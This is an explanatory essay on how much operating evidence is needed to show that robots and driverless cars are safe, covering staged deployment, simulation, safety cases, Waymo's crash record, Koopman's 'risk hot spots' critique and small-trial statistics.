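Suppose a stop fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, ten times too often for level d, and technicians test it every 5,000 hours. The stop will be out of action about 2.5% of the time. If a fence keeps people away, so that someone needs the stop only once in 100,000 hours, its failures will cause an average of one injury in 4 million hours. A fleet with this stop would have a 47% chance of completing 3 million hours without an injury.

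Suppose the owner removes the fence and someone needs the stop once every 100 hours. When the stop fails, someone will almost always need it before the next test. If technicians repair it after each injury, its failures will lead to an injury about every 100,000 hours, 40 times as often as behind the fence. Hours of operation behind barriers therefore provide little evidence of safety in shared space, even if the robot has not changed. They can still show how often a robot falls or drops things, if the maker records this.

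### The circle of proof and permission

A maker needs a large fleet to collect millions of operating hours as evidence of reliability. But if regulators and customers want that evidence before they accept a large fleet, the maker can never collect it. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) describes this circular problem for driverless cars.

Strigini (2021) cites an estimate by the research organisation RAND that a company would need 275 million test miles to show a rate of about one death per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving non-stop at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Koopman (2023) told San Francisco's transport authority that proving safety would take over 100 million miles. At the time, each company had driven about 5 million miles there. Waymo has since passed 270 million driverless miles across its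 cities, but only because regulators let it grow before it had that proof.

One way round the circle is to release robots in stages. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, propose a method for keeping the risk acceptable at each stage while safe operation builds confidence for the next. The rule of three gives a rough idea of the trade-off between the risk in each stage and the number of stages. If the true injury rate were at the upper limit, a stage that doubles the total clean hours could cause three injuries on average, while a stage that adds a tenth could cause 0.3. Starting from 65,000 clean hours, a maker would reach 3 million hours in six doublings or about 40 of the smaller stages.

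Counting near misses can speed this up. If there are 100 near misses for every injury, a maker can show that injuries are rarer than one in a million hours by showing that near misses are rarer than one in 10,000, which takes only 30,000 hours without a near miss. But the ratio is hard to know, and it may change when the robot moves to a new place. Koopman and Wagner also warn makers against setting a low standard for the first release in the expectation that later updates will fix the bugs.

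The first stage has no operating record, so confidence in it has to come from other evidence, such as simulation, where engineers can repeat dangerous situations thousands of times without hurting anyone. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced each driver with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

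But engineers can simulate only what they have seen or thought of. Koopman and Wagner imagine a company that bases 10 billion simulated miles on 100 million miles of recorded driving. If there are 1,000 kinds of rare event, and each happens once in 100 million miles on average, about 370 of them will be missing from the recordings. Together, these will happen about once every 270,000 miles, so a large fleet will meet them every day. Engineers also have to check the simulator against reality, especially for robots that touch things, because a small error in the simulated friction can change whether a glass slips.

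A safety case brings the different kinds of evidence together in one argument. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a review of how to justify trust in robots, recommends that a safety case name the exact robot, software version, tools, tasks and surroundings it covers, and list the changes that would require new tests. These details make it easier for an outsider to find a weak assumption, such as a braking distance that engineers measured only on dry floors. But a well-organised argument can still be wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of how badly assessments made before operation can fail.

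Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a certain property. A proof covers every case in the engineers' model, including cases that nobody tested. This works well for a simple layer that brakes the robot before it reaches a line, but it is much harder to apply to a whole robot whose behavior is learned. Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Embodied AI Reliable*, point out that a goal such as "do not harm humans" is too vague to prove, while individual pixels mean too little to reason about. They suggest proving properties of a description at a level between the two, such as a list of objects and their positions. The proof would hold only if the robot's perception had produced that description correctly.

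### How doubt limits a proof

When engineers calculate a very small risk, even a slight doubt about their proof or safety case can outweigh it. Strigini (2025) considers a system whose engineers have calculated a 1 in 10 million chance of an accident per mission. If there is a 10% chance that they are wrong and the true figure is 1 in 100, the overall chance is about 1 in 1,000, or 10,000 times what they calculated.

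Safe operation reduces the doubt. After 500 clean missions, the 10% doubt in this example falls to less than 0.1%, because a system with a 1 in 100 chance of an accident would probably have had one by then. The overall chance of an accident per mission drops to about 7 in a million.

Assuming the worst about what happens if the engineers are wrong can make a system look safer than it is. Suppose the true chance of failure in that case is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100. The system starts out safer, but 500 clean missions are much weaker evidence against this possibility, and the overall chance of failure is still about 63 in a million. Zhao and colleagues warn that naive attempts at caution can produce such overoptimistic results. In their method, conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only beliefs they can defend, such as being 90% sure that a system meets its target. The method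 then finds the least favourable set of probabilities that fits both those beliefs and the test results.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars have the largest published safety record of any robots that work among the public. Through June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of people driving in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Reduction |
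|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag inflates in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Over the whole distance, Waymo's cars were in about 180 injury crashes, compared with about 1,020 expected for human drivers. Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, and counts them whoever was at fault. It takes the human crashes from police records and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's cars would still have had about 74% fewer injury crashes than expected for human drivers.

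The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo had driven too few miles, and does not adjust for the time of day. Waymo also does not compare deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough. At one death per 100 million miles, roughly the American average, human drivers would be expected to have between two and three deaths over this distance, with about a 7% chance of none.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, supports the main result. It examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The second figure is based on only 64 Waymo crashes and varies by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35%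 fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute also warns that the federal data are too poor to monitor a large expansion. Companies must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers its mileage, so nobody can calculate its rivals' crash rates.

Some critics think the comparison makes it too easy for autonomous cars to look safe. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, objects to comparing new cars full of safety features with a population that includes drunk drivers and 20-year-old cars. Waymo cites a study that partly answers this objection by comparing its cars with human-driven cars from recent model years. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer insurance claims for injuries.

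Others object to measuring safety per mile. In Streetsblog New York City's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026), the journalist David Zipper warns that robotaxis may replace public transport or lead people to take more car trips. Waymo replies that total driving would have to grow by more than 80% to cancel the benefit, but the effect depends on what its trips replace. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, the total number of injury crashes falls as long as more than 18 of every 100 Waymo miles replace miles that people would have driven. If most passengers would otherwise have taken a train, the number could rise. The article also reports that traffic injuries in San Francisco did not fall between 2023 and 2025. This is weak evidence either way, because Waymo accounts for a tiny share of driving. In the institute's study, people drove more than 4,000 miles for every driverless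 Waymo mile.

Crash counts also leave out some kinds of harm, such as harm to a patient whose ambulance is delayed. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) mentions blocked emergency vehicles, cars parked in cycle lanes and cars that pass school buses.

Waymo's cars may also contribute to crashes by being too cautious. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Most of the mistakes that Waymo's cars made involved excessive caution. In October 2025, a Waymo that was not approved for freeways took a wrong turn onto one and stopped in the right-hand lane. Just over two minutes later, a driver going round it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet.

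### When a good average is not enough

Koopman argues that a good average safety record is necessary but does not excuse repeated failures in a recognisable situation. He calls such patterns risk hot spots. In his example, every American car becomes driverless and road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children on school crossings, hit by speeding cars that have run a red light. Hardly anyone would accept that result, even with far fewer deaths overall.

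In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman proposes that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in any specific situation. His main real example is school buses. Austin's school district had recorded 24 violations by Waymo's local fleet of about 200 cars, a rate of 12%, while he puts the rate for human drivers at around 1%. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because a robotaxi spends much more of the day on the road than a private car does. If it drives five times as far, its rate per mile is about 2.4 times the human one. However, Waymo's cars kept making the same mistake after two attempts to fix it, whereas about 98% of the people who received a ticket did not receive a second.

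Waymo responded to one violation by citing its low rate of pedestrian injuries, but a low average rate can hide dangerous behavior that occurs only in rare situations and has not yet injured anyone. Even if none of the 24 violations injured a child, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one injury in every eight violations.

Those who defend judging robots by their average performance reply that people focus on robots' worst moments and forget what human drivers do. Education Week (2026) reports that in January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran across the street near her school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* argues that if the car braked hard and a human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed, the incident counts in the technology's favour. This is a fair test and close to Koopman's own, since both compare the car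 with a person in the same situation. Koopman would also ask whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly outside a school.

The two sides disagree most about what a company should do while a known fault remains. Defenders of averages can point out that if Waymo's cars were taken off the road, more people would drive and more would be injured. Koopman would withdraw the cars only from the situation they cannot handle. School districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo not to operate while children were travelling to and from school, and he notes that it refused in Austin. Waymo says it has avoided 841 injury crashes. If such a restriction had shifted 5% of its miles to human drivers, about 42 of those crashes would have happened, far fewer than if the whole service had stopped.

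The case for a narrow restriction is even stronger where a robot's average safety record does not cover the conditions in question. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November after what the DMV called "recurrent incursions" into construction zones, according to Scripps News. Waymo cited its 95% reduction in serious crashes, but that figure covers only ordinary streets.

### Why updates weaken old evidence

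Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many versions of its software. The company says that separating the miles by version would leave too little data for each. Combining them is reasonable for judging whether the service has prevented injuries so far, but less so for judging whether the version now on the road is safe. Koopman points out that Waymo drove most of its miles with earlier software, and the school-bus error shows how an update can break something that used to work.

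Starting from zero after each update would be slow. At the human rate of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, a new version would need about 14 million miles without one to show that it was no worse than people. A company driving 4 million miles a week could do that in less than a month. Showing the same for deaths would take RAND's 275 million miles, or more than a year of driving, and the company would probably update the software many times in that period.

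Evidence of a robot's reliability keeps some of its value when the robot's operating conditions change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) criticise the usual practice of either keeping all of this evidence or discarding it. In their example, a driverless car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, and assessors are 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. In that case, 1,000 winter traffic scenarios without a failure can replace about 120 new summer ones. More winter driving adds less and less, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether summer is as safe.

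The method requires a good reason to believe that the new conditions are no worse. Weather records can provide one for summer roads, but no such reason exists for a Digit leaving its work cell. The researchers leave software changes to future work. To justify relying on earlier evidence after a software change, a company would need more than the intention to improve the robot, since the update that caused the school-bus error was presumably also meant as an improvement.

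Companies also need to record what kind of failure occurred. Suppose two versions of a safety monitor each make four errors in 50,000 decisions. If the first makes four needless stops and the second misses four hazards, their error rates are equal, but the second is more dangerous. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) finds that records without this detail can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

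A maker can match the amount of retesting to the change. A new gripper might need new tests of grasping and force, while a retrained policy might require repeating nearly all the tests. The maker can also keep a permanent set of tests based on past failures and install each update on a few robots first.

### Comparing small trials

Researchers often test a new robot policy in only 10 to 50 runs, because someone has to reset the scene each time. The rule of three applies here too, with attempts in place of hours. A robot that succeeds 20 times out of 20 could still fail about 15% of the time. Showing 99% reliability takes about 300 successes in a row, and showing Brooks's 99.9% takes about 3,000.

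By this measure, Generalist's 1,800 blocks in a row show a success rate of at least 99.8%. AgiBot's 17,625 pieces, with no more than two failures, show at least 99.96%. Both calculations assume that the attempts were independent and that neither company chose its best run to publish.

Showing that one policy is more reliable than another can take many runs, especially when their success rates are close. Suppose policy A succeeds in 18 of 20 runs (90%) and policy B in 14 of 20 (70%). If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large would still appear about 24% of the time by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 90% and 70%, researchers need about 60 runs of each policy. To have the same chance of distinguishing 95% from 90%, they need about 430 of each.

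Researchers can learn more from a small trial by testing both policies from the same starting positions. Suppose B fails wherever A fails, and also in four other positions. Only those four positions distinguish the policies. If the policies were equally good, all four would favour the same one 1 time in 8. This is stronger evidence than the unpaired comparison, but still not conclusive. The order of the runs should be random, so that a warm motor or fading daylight does not favour one policy. The person who judges success should not know which policy is running.

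Researchers also need to fix the number of runs and the definition of success in advance. If a laboratory tests five versions in 20 runs each, and each version has a true success rate of 80%, there is a 68% chance that at least one will succeed 18 or more times. Reporting only the best result would make that version's success rate look like at least 90%. Testing it again in new runs gives a fairer estimate.

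A success rate can also hide dangerous behaviour. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends counting safe successes, in which the robot completes the task without an unacceptable violation, and reporting unsafe successes separately. If a robot empties a dishwasher in all 20 runs, but in three of them swings a knife through a space where someone might be standing, it has 17 safe successes and three unsafe ones.
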